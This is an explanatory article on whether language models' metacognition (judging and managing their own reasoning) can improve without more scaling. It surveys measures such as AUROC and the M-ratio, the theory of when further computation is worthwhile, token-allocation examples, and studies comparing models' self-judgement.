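# Can language models get better at managing their own thinking without more scaling, and do developers have reason to make them?

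## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking and use that judgement to direct it. People use it when they reread a contract because one clause looked odd, or give up on a crossword clue and move to the next. Psychologists have studied metacognition in people for decades, and since about 2023 researchers have also studied it in language models. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write text one small piece at a time. They can give wrong answers with great confidence and use a lot of computing on a problem they have already solved.

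Developers have improved language models largely by scaling, which means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more training data, more computing power and, lately, longer reasoning before each answer. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (posted 12 February 2026), Seth Herd asks whether models' metacognition can improve by other means. Herd spent about two decades building neural network models of human thought and now works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

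Herd argues that written text shows grammar and meaning on every page, but shows reasoning less directly, and shows metacognition, or how people manage their reasoning, less directly still. A network that learns from text should therefore learn metacognition poorly. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, ought to help, though Herd suspects that it mostly selects among skills a model already has. He answers "Probably" to the question of whether metacognition can improve beyond scaling. His strongest reason is that better metacognition might get more out of any given model, which gives developers an incentive to work on it. He also expects some of the many possible approaches to yield easy gains. He finds published studies of little help in judging whether the improvement will happen soon.

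The incentive explains why developers would look for improvements. The more developers look, the more likely they are to find any, but only if such improvements exist.

### Four claims

Herd's answer combines four claims that need different evidence. The first is that a fixed model, one whose size and pretraining stay the same, could judge and manage its own work better than it does. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text from a huge collection of text.) The second is that some method can produce this improvement. The third is that developers gain more from using the method than they spend on it. The fourth is that all this will happen soon.

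Room for improvement does not guarantee a way to achieve it, since a model's errors may be detectable in principle even if every technique that anyone tries fails. Even a method that works may bring no overall gain, because a checking procedure can take more time and compute than preventing the mistakes is worth.

Herd can be right about room, method and gain while the timing remains unknown. Suppose a university group trains a small model to stop reasoning once it is likely to be right, and the model then uses half the computing with no loss of accuracy. That experiment would show room, a method and a gain, but not when a leading developer will sell a model that works this way. The method may fail on larger models, the developer may have better uses for its staff, or it may have done the same thing a year ago and published nothing. Forecasting the date requires either a rate of progress,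 measured repeatedly over time, or knowledge of what developers plan, and a single laboratory comparison on one model provides neither.

### Why longer reasoning costs money

The efficiency argument depends on how models use computing. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the model runs a full calculation through its parameters, drawing on the tokens before it. Producing twice as many tokens therefore takes at least about twice the computing, and the user waits longer.

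A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The tokens in these steps, called reasoning tokens, can far outnumber those in the answer. Developers generally charge for them even when the user never sees them. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an answer that takes 5,000 tokens costs five cents, and a million such answers cost $50,000. If the model had already reached its final answer after 3,000 tokens each time, $20,000 of that paid for tokens that didn't change the answer.

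Stopping early can lose an answer that a little more work would have found. The saving depends on distinguishing these cases from those where more work wouldn't help, and the theory of when another step of computation is worthwhile gives the exact rule.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, describe thinking as having an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or ends an action. Control needs monitoring to guide it because control alone gives the meta-level no information about the object level.

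*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (Koriat, 2007) uses the example of a student preparing for an exam. The student reads the material, connects it to what they already know and tries to memorise it. Meanwhile, they judge how well they have learned each part (monitoring) and decide whether to go over it again, try another way of learning it or stop studying (control).

People are not especially good at this. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, then recalled 49% on the later test. The students had only one study session per item, so the result may understate what people manage with practice. Nelson and Narens suggest that students who test themselves straight away may be recalling the item from short-term memory, where it will not last. If so, the students made a sensible decision to stop based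 on a wrong judgement of what they had learned, and the error was in monitoring.

Suppose a reasoning model reaches x = 7 while working on an algebra problem. Monitoring is estimating how likely that result is to be right, or whether more work would help. Control is what the model does with the estimate. It may give the answer, put 7 back into the equation as a check, start again by another method, ask the user for a missing figure, or abstain, which means declining to answer. A model can fail at monitoring and control separately. It may have no usable sign that 7 is wrong, or it may have such a sign in its internal calculations and answer "7" anyway. The distinction matters for Herd's argument because getting a model to use a signal it already has could be an easy gain.

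Herd distinguishes ordinary thinking from metacognition in a similar way. Working out three plus negative five is a cognitive skill, whereas the thought "better double-check that logic before answering" is about one's own thinking. He uses "metacognitive skill" to mean reliably having such a thought when it is needed. He believes most of these skills have become automatic in people, which makes them hard to notice.

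Researchers on language models use the word "metacognition" much more loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. Many papers apply the term to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. That is too broad for testing Herd's claim, because a model that rewrites every answer, good or bad, is not acting on any judgement of its work. The narrower sense is monitoring plus control that depends on that monitoring. A model has metacognition in this sense, whether or not it is conscious, to the extent that it is less confident when it is wrong and acts according to its confidence.

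### Measuring confidence

Most measures of monitoring compare a model's confidence with its results. Researchers get the confidence by asking the model for a number or by reading the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers and eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model can be good at either without being good at the other.

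A model that answers ten questions, gets six right and reports 60% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to recheck, because it is the same for the four wrong answers as for the six right ones. Someone with time to recheck four answers would have to pick them at random, and would catch 1.6 errors on average.

The usual score for discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the model carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten answers above make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The table compares that model with two others that also get six out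 of ten. Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that level of confidence.

| Confidence reported | Calibration error | AUROC | Errors caught by rechecking the four least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 1.6 on average |
| 80% on five right and one wrong, 30% on one right and three wrong | 4 | 0.79 | 3 |
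| 80% on all six right, 30% on all four wrong | 24 | 1.00 | 4 |

The model with the worst calibration gives the most useful information about which of its answers are wrong. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) makes the same point with a model that reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time, then measures how much discrimination helps in practice. Cacioli tested four small open models on factual questions and kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2, the most accurate of the four. Gemma-2 gained least because its confidence was the least informative. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination, since a developer can relabel a model's "80%" as "100%" after the fact, but no relabelling can separate answers that all have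 the same confidence.

### The M-ratio

AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier, so a model with a higher AUROC may be better at the task without being better at judging its own answers. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains this with an extreme case. Someone who guesses at random between two options is right half the time by luck, and no amount of self-knowledge could identify the lucky guesses. A stronger performer has more evidence, both for answering and for judging the answer.

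The M-ratio corrects for this. It comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that treats a two-way choice as a reading on a noisy scale. Say the task is to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The two kinds produce overlapping spreads of internal evidence, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it as

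d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A model that labels 84% of positive sentences "positive", and 16% of negative ones "positive" by mistake, has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

Meta-d′ comes from the model's confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal judge, one who wasted no evidence, would need to produce those ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If meta-d′ is 1.4 in this example, the M-ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the available evidence between making the decision and judging it.

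Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the measure to three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, all clearly below 1. AUROC followed d′ closely across tasks, and in one comparison it ranked two results in the opposite order from the M-ratio.

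This is direct evidence of room for improvement, but it is narrow because the tasks are simple and newer models have since replaced the three tested. A score of 1 is also a theoretical ideal, so the distance from it does not show how much any method could raise the score. In a second experiment, which bears on control, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give that answer in all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most cases. Changing the prompt alone therefore altered how cautiously the models decided.

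The M-ratio works only for two-way choices. Cacioli withdrew results from using it on open-ended questions because, without a two-way decision to supply d′, the calculation pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. The survey by Liu and colleagues still relies on those withdrawn figures. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on human data and judged none perfect, and many depended strongly on task performance. For most questions people ask a chatbot, AUROC is the practical choice, used to compare cases where accuracy is about equal.

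### What counts as going beyond scaling

An improvement in metacognition goes beyond scaling if the model's size and pretraining stay constant. A difference in metacognition between two equally capable models also counts if it comes from how their developers trained them. A larger successor that is better at judging itself does not count.

Researchers can work on an existing model in two ways. They can leave its weights (another name for the parameters) alone and change the scaffold, which is the prompts and software that direct the model's work. Or they can change the weights through further training with a new objective, such as a reward for accurate confidence. A new scaffold is cheap to try. Further training costs more and may harm other abilities, so it must produce a larger gain to be worthwhile.

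Longer reasoning is itself a form of scaling, so the test has to count reasoning tokens. A scaffold that makes a model check every answer five times keeps the model's size constant but multiplies its tokens. The scaffold passes only if it beats the plain model at an equal number of tokens or matches it with fewer. More of the current reasoning training raises a similar problem. One reader replied to Herd that enough of it should improve metacognition without any special effort. Herd allows that this is possible, but the improvement would then come from scaling.

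Accuracy also has to stay stable, because otherwise a gain in AUROC may only mean that the questions became easier for the model. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, further training improved how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy stayed largely stable, so the improvement probably reflects better self-judgement.

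Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret, because developers rarely disclose everything that differs between them. Results can be unclear even when the models are closely matched. Cacioli tested two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B with the same size and pretraining, one of which had been further trained by Meta to follow instructions. On one set of questions, the plain version's confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were right, against 26% for the instruction-trained version. On a second set, the instruction-trained version did better, at 15.7% against 14.5%. The two versions also differed in accuracy by more than ten points on the first set. Automatic scoring can also distort comparisons. Cacioli's original scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mainly because it failed on long-winded ones. Correcting it overturned the paper's earlier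 finding that the less accurate models had the more informative confidence.

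## Theory: how judging its own work lets a model spend less computing

Long before language models existed, researchers asked when a machine should stop thinking and act. In 1968 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much examining each one would improve its choice of move, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) recount in *Selecting Computations*. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, developed this into a general theory, now known as rational metareasoning, which treats every step of thought as an action that takes time and may improve the decision.

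### The value of a computation

The benefit of thinking is that it may lead to a better decision. The value of a computation is therefore

(expected value of the best action after the computation) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of the computation).

A rational agent performs the computation with the highest value, and acts once no computation has a positive value.

The formula becomes simpler for a question with one right answer. Let V be the value of a right answer, p the model's present chance of being right, and p′ its chance after more thought. The model should think further only if

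V(p′ − p) > cost of the extra tokens.

If a right answer is worth $1 and 10,000 more tokens cost $0.10, the model should continue only if those tokens would raise its chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

The model doesn't know in advance what further thinking will show, so p′ is an average over the possible results. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance and answer B 40%. A check might move A to 68% or 52%, with equal probability. A stays ahead either way, so the check can't change the answer and p′ is still 60%. A stronger check might move A to 90% or 30%, again with equal probability. If A falls to 30%, the model switches to B, which then has a 70% chance, so p′ is the average of 90% and 70%, or 80%. That check is worth up to $0.20.

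A rule that considers only the next step of thinking often stops too early, because it may take several steps to change an answer. Hay and colleagues prove that such a rule never continues when it should stop. They also prove that, on average, an ideal agent spends no more on thinking than it would gain from learning the truth. A model with a 70% chance of being right on a question worth $1 can gain at most $0.30 from more thinking, which buys 30,000 tokens at $10 per million.

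The right amount of thought also depends on the penalty for each second spent. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, modelled a process whose result is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds, where k is the speed of improvement. Each second adds less value than the one before, but carries the same penalty, c. The best time to stop is when the gain from another second equals c, at t = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds. Doubling c reduces it to 2.23 seconds.

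De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the theory into a training method. They scored each piece of reasoning by how much it raised the log probability that the model gave to the right answer, minus a penalty for each token. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning per question, and they trained it on those that scored above the average for that question. The trained models wrote 23–32% fewer tokens than models from a similar method that rewards only correctness, and were generally more accurate. But the score requires the right answer, which is available only during training, so on a new question the model has to estimate for itself whether more thought would help.

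### Why confidence alone is not enough

The rule depends on the expected gain, p′ − p, which p alone doesn't determine. At 95% confidence, a model can gain at most 5 points, so at the prices above it should stop. At 5% confidence, it should also stop if the problem is too hard for it, since another 10,000 tokens would leave it at about 5%. But if it has just found a promising method, it has reason to continue.

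In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) prove that ignoring this difference can lead to very large losses. They consider two unfinished attempts with the same tiny chance of being right if stopped now. One would reach the right answer with one more token, and the other would run on at length and fail. The best policy continues the first and stops the second. A policy that stops at a fixed level of confidence has to treat them alike, and the resulting loss has no upper limit, even if the confidence estimates are exact and the threshold is the best available.

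The same logic applies when a system makes several independent attempts at each question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, attempt k + 1 adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of at least one success. After four attempts, a fifth adds 8.2 points if p is 20%, but only 1 point if p is 1% and about 0.01 points if p is 90%. Extra attempts therefore help most on questions of medium difficulty, as Bae (2026) explains in *Give Up to Get More*. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computing between questions and found at least 13 that give the hardest questions the most attempts. The best such rule achieved at least half of the possible gain on question sets that the models mostly solved. On hard sets it achieved at most 13%, even when given each question's true success rate, because it wasted attempts on hopeless questions.

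Current models may be poor at giving up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and reasoning models on the same visual puzzles. On a given puzzle, people spent longer on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed, whereas models wrote more when they failed. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the pattern for models comes from comparing different models.

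A model's confidence is still useful for identifying questions that don't need more work. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) sampled up to 64 answers per question and chose the most common one. The extra answers changed accuracy by less than 0.2% on questions where the model became confident early, and raised it from 49.0% to 54.5% on the others. But low confidence alone couldn't identify in advance the 45.5% of low-confidence questions that were still wrong after 64 answers.

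### An allocation example

Suppose a model has to answer 100 questions, of which 70 are easy and need 1,000 tokens each, and 30 are hard and need 10,000 each. Giving every question 10,000 tokens solves them all and uses 1,000,000 tokens. If the model gave each question only the tokens it needs, it would use 70,000 + 300,000 = 370,000.

Suppose a monitor decides which questions get the long budget. It correctly flags 90% of the hard questions and wrongly flags 20% of the easy ones. It gives 10,000 tokens to 27 hard and 14 easy questions, and 1,000 tokens to the other 59. The total is 469,000 tokens, and the model fails the three hard questions the monitor missed.

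| Allocation | Tokens | Saving | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens for every question | 1,000,000 | none | 0 |
| Perfect allocation | 370,000 | 63% | 0 |
| Imperfect monitor | 469,000 | 53% | 3 |
| Imperfect monitor that uses 200 tokens per question | 489,000 | 51% | 3 |
| Long budget for 41 questions picked at random | 469,000 | 53% | about 18 |

In the last row, random choice saves as many tokens as the free monitor, so the saving alone is not evidence of good judgement. The evidence of the monitor's skill is that it keeps about 15 answers that random choice loses.

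The saving per question is

(long budget − short budget) × (share of questions that get the short budget) − (cost of judging),

which here is 9,000 × 0.59 − 200 = 5,110 tokens.

How much computing a model can save by judging its own work depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If every question needed 10,000 tokens, even a perfect monitor would save nothing. With 95 easy questions and five hard ones, it would save 85.5%. Real workloads show a similar effect. Bae notes that Damani and colleagues' (2025) method saved 0–10% on a full set of chat requests, but 25–40% on a subset that combined the most and least variable ones. In an earlier paper, *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026), Bae found no detectable gain from reallocating computing among similar problems in combinatorial optimisation, a field outside language models, but later corrected that to a gain of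 1.1–1.6%. Bae also warns in that paper that choosing an allocation and testing it on the same samples can make luck look like a gain.

A monitor can miss fewer hard questions by flagging more questions, but it then also flags more easy ones, and the model uses extra computing on them. Reducing both errors requires a signal that better distinguishes hard questions from easy ones.

Judging reduces the saving by only two points if it takes 200 tokens per question, but at 5,310 tokens it would cancel the saving completely. Horvitz and Breese pointed out in 1990 that time spent planning how to solve a problem is no longer available for solving it, so there is an ideal split between the two. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested different splits of a 10,000-token budget on 15 hard programming tasks. Giving 80% to writing code and 10% to reviewing it solved 14 of the 15, while splits that favoured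 review solved almost none.

**Cost of a missed error.** At $10 per million tokens, the monitor that uses 200 tokens per question saves $5.11 but loses three answers. If a right answer is worth $1, the net gain is $2.11. If it is worth more than about $1.70, giving every question the long budget is better. A monitor may therefore be accurate enough for casual questions but not for valuable ones. The calculation also changes if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, although many scoring rules reward guessing.

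### Why the saving has a ceiling

No monitor can save more than 63% of the tokens in this example, because the other 370,000 are all necessary. Going from 1,000,000 tokens to 370,000 makes the model 2.7 times as efficient, and better judgement can't improve on that. Further progress would require the model to solve the problems in fewer tokens, which is a different skill.

Better allocation also doesn't let a model solve problems that it couldn't solve with unlimited tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes a model's accuracy with g tokens as p_max × φ(g), where p_max is its accuracy with unlimited tokens and φ(g) is a fraction that rises towards 1 as g increases. Deciding when to stop affects how many tokens the model uses, and so φ, but doesn't change p_max. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), 31.8% of problems went unsolved at every token budget tested. On such problems, a good monitor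 could only reduce the number of tokens wasted.

The distinction is easy to miss when the budget is fixed. If the model has only 370,000 tokens for the 100 questions, an equal share is 3,700 each, which solves the 70 easy ones. Giving each question only the tokens it needs solves all 100. The score rises by 30 points, even though the model could already solve every question with enough tokens. In this sense, Herd can be right that better metacognition gets more out of a given model, even if the hardest problems stay unsolved.

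In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much six open reasoning models could gain from stopping at the best point on mathematics, science and programming questions. They recorded 16 attempts per question, cut each one off at many points and made the model answer from there. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the model's answers first reached their highest accuracy. They then calculated how well a perfect controller could do with three kinds of choice. With full reasoning, the models were 72.3% accurate.

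| What the perfect controller chooses | Token budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | about 73% |
| A token limit for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| A stopping point for each attempt | 14.2% | about 81% |

The gap between the last two rows is the benefit of judging the work in progress. Two attempts at the same question can need different amounts of reasoning, so a controller that sets the limit beforehand can't match one that monitors each attempt. The gain in accuracy comes from stopping before the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

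These ceilings are probably somewhat too high. The perfect controller chooses its stopping points after seeing the graded answers, so it benefits from lucky measurements. It also only has to match the average accuracy of full reasoning, so it can give up on a question that takes a lot of computing and make up the lost accuracy on others. Guan and colleagues tested one public method for each of the three kinds of control, and each fell short of its ceiling. How often extra reasoning does harm is also uncertain. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks at about 1,500 tokens on easy mathematics problems and 8,000 on hard ones, and that tokens beyond 12,000 do harm on average. But *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) finds that curves of accuracy against length overstate the harm when they average only over the attempts still running at each length.

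### What allocation has achieved so far

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They sorted competition mathematics problems into five levels by how often a PaLM 2 model solved them. For each level, they chose the best way to use a fixed amount of computing, such as revising one answer repeatedly or writing many separate answers. This matched the standard method, which picks the best of many separate answers, with about a quarter of the computing. Each problem had the same token budget, so the gain came from choosing a suitable method for each one. But the comparison left out the computing used to sort the problems, which took 2,048 samples of each. On the hardest problems, extra computing helped very little.

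*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method also depends on the model and on the verifier, the program that scores the model's answers, so a policy tuned for one model may not suit another. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) dealt with the more realistic case in which nobody knows the difficulty beforehand. Its method shares one computing budget across a batch of questions and learns as it works which ones should get more computing.

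The results from 2026 largely agree with the theory. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculated the best allocation for DeepSeek-V3, which gave the extra computing mainly to problems of middle difficulty. Ehab and colleagues trained OS-Pruner to weigh the expected gain from more reasoning against the computing it would use. It shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 59.3% on school arithmetic and 52.8% on a medium-difficulty mathematics test, but by only 6.9% on olympiad-style problems, because most of the reasoning on those was useful. Accuracy changed by less than three points in each case.

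Today's best models may save less computing than the invented example suggests, because the example's baseline uses the same amount on every question. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents that lay out analog circuits, OpenAI's GPT-series agents already did more work on larger circuits. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better judgement.

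### The signal that theory takes for granted

All of this assumes that the model, or a system around it, can estimate the gain from more work. We can use theory to calculate how much estimates of a given quality would help, but not to determine whether real models' estimates are good enough.

Bae's experiments give an idea of how accurate such judgments must be. With an automatic check for right answers and records of how a related model had done on the same problems, allocating computing better raised the share that a small model solved from 14% to 27%. The benefit shrank as Bae added noise to the records, and it disappeared once their rank correlation with the model's true success rates fell to between about 0.3 and 0.55, depending on the model and the allocation method. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists have the same order, and 0 means no relation.) Almost all of the gain also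 vanished when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers.

Such records rarely exist for a user's new question. Bae also asked strong language models to judge each problem's difficulty from its text, but their judgements correlated at only 0.36–0.40 with the weakest models' success rates. Using those judgements gained at most 1.7 points. A model's own internal activity may contain a better signal, but only experiments on real models can establish whether it does.

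The model must also act on the signal. Bae describes a study by Fan and colleagues (2026) that gave reasoning models a single token budget for a whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and did little to ration their tokens.

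## Tests across models: whether larger and newer models judge themselves better

If larger and newer models already judge their own work better, developers can get better metacognition just by scaling, and Herd's separate route matters less. Liu and colleagues, whose July 2026 survey is the broadest review of the field, found that studies fairly consistently link model size to metacognitive ability. They base this on three studies that looked at different things, including how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones and whether a model can notice a concept researchers have inserted into its internal activity.

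The link between size and ability is based on few data points. According to Liu and colleagues, almost all of the models either had under 9 billion parameters or were large commercial models whose developers don't disclose their size. The data therefore include few mid-sized models, and the commercial ones can't be plotted by size.

### Model size

In one of the three studies, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), self-judgment did not improve steadily with model size. Park and colleagues asked models of several sizes whether they knew the answer to a question, then compared the replies with the models' actual answers. Before further training, the 3-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.601, lower than the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions. After training aimed at self-knowledge, every size reached about 0.75. Within this small range of sizes, the training made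 more difference than the number of parameters.

Some evidence favours newer models. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman tested models with games in which they do better if they act on their own confidence, so the results don't depend on self-reports. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong signs of this ability. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-5, unlike the older GPT-4o, was about as good as people at explaining how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision.

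Larger models get more answers right, which tends to raise AUROC, so the more telling cases are those in which accuracy rises with size but discrimination doesn't. Sha and colleagues found such cases in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*. They ran five experiments on 17 models from five series, each series being one developer's models in several sizes. Larger models reasoned better, but their confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better, and in some series the smallest model separated them best. All the experiments used puzzles about manipulating digits, which are easy to score but very different from most of what people ask a model to do.

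A small pilot with newer models suggests the same thing. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), five of OpenAI's GPT models answered 108 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 0.919 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 0.873 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 0.786 | 4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.3% | 0.644 | 31 |

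GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC. The fifth and newest model, GPT-5.5, has no AUROC because the questions were too easy for it, and calculating one requires wrong answers. Most of the scored models made only four to six errors each, so one mistake made with high confidence can change the ranking. GPT-5-nano made enough errors for a steadier estimate, and it was the worst of the four at both answering the questions and judging its answers.

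Cacioli had far more data, 8,000 questions per model. The share of uncertainty that confidence removed differed almost twofold between the four small open models, and accuracy did not predict it. On one set of questions, the more accurate models tended to have less informative confidence (a rank correlation of −0.80), and on the other there was no relation. The largest of the four, Gemma-2, came last on the first set and second to last on the second. But the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is only weak evidence about models a hundred times that size.

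### Reasoning and instruction training

Sha and colleagues traced the lack of improvement to the reasoning that large models write before they answer. Long reasoning that varied little between attempts raised accuracy but made it harder for a model to tell afterwards whether it was right, possibly because an answer at the end of a long derivation looks like the only possible conclusion. If step 12 is "so the total is 418", the model will give 418 a probability close to 1 even if step 3 contained a mistake.

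Liu and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on reasoning written by a large one. They report that it too weakened the small models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers often use distillation to make cheap reasoning models, so this side effect could be common if it also occurs outside digit puzzles.

An earlier paper, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), compared models trained only to follow instructions with two kinds of reasoning model, one trained to imitate written reasoning and the other also trained by reinforcement learning. On questions that require reasoning, both kinds were more accurate and better calibrated than the instruction-trained models. Reinforcement learning improved calibration further, even when the training was in mathematics and the test was in science. On factual questions the benefit was less consistent, and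 small models that had only learned by imitation were often worse calibrated than the instruction-trained ones.

Both results can be true, because one concerns calibration and the other discrimination. If a model reports 90% confidence on every answer, raising its accuracy from 60% to 85% greatly improves its calibration but not its discrimination.

Reasoning training may also make models less willing to admit that a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions. Many of the questions lacked necessary information, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. All of the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The test also covers only part of metacognition,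 because a model could be good at noticing that a question leaves out a needed figure and still be unable to tell which ordinary questions it gets wrong.

The effects of other post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, are less clear, and Liu and colleagues consider them unsettled. Their main evidence that instruction training harms self-judgement in science comes from an early version of Cacioli's paper comparing two Llama-3 models, which used M-ratio figures that Cacioli later withdrew. In the corrected results, the model without instruction training still did better in science and technology, where its confidence removed 25.6% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were right, against 14.0% for the instruction-trained model. In sports the instruction-trained model did better, at 35.0% against 26.9%.

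This comparison also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each token. The figures above come from a temperature of 1.0. When Cacioli lowered it to 0.3, the plain version's confidence became much less informative, while the instruction-trained version's hardly changed. The plain version's overall figure fell from 30% to roughly 20%, which would put it behind the instruction-trained version's 26%.

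### Predicting success before starting

In most of these tests, the model gives its confidence after it has answered. To decide whether to take on a task, it needs to estimate its chance of success before starting. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such estimates in models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

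In the first of their three experiments, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks and separately attempted them. Every model's estimates were too high on average. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the others, as measured by AUROC. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. However, the least capable Claude models had low AUROCs, and most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

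Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in this experiment because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before predicting that it would succeed. This made the test fair, but the scores don't measure how well these models judge themselves in ordinary use, when they can reason first.

The second experiment added money. A model received nine offers of programming work in a row and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and after each accepted job it learned whether it had succeeded. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the half it could solve and earn an average of $0.50 per offer.

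GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose although its AUROC didn't improve. It made better use of its existing, modest ability to tell which jobs it would succeed at. If it succeeds at 65% of the jobs it accepts, accepting half of all offers earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per offer. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also learned to earn more. Opus 4, a larger Claude model, did worse than every Sonnet model.

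All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too optimistic. The problem was therefore in monitoring rather than control. No model fully corrected its optimism, even after failing half of its tasks.

The third experiment used 499 real, multi-step software repair tasks. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly became confident about the tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting point as they slowly became confident about the other tasks too. Most of the OpenAI models improved a little, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model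 in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the rest, and sometimes did worse, even though they could reason freely in this experiment.

A model whose confidence rises while it is failing gets no signal to stop. This fits the comparison of people and reasoning models on visual puzzles, in which the models wrote more when they failed.

### Judging the question and judging oneself

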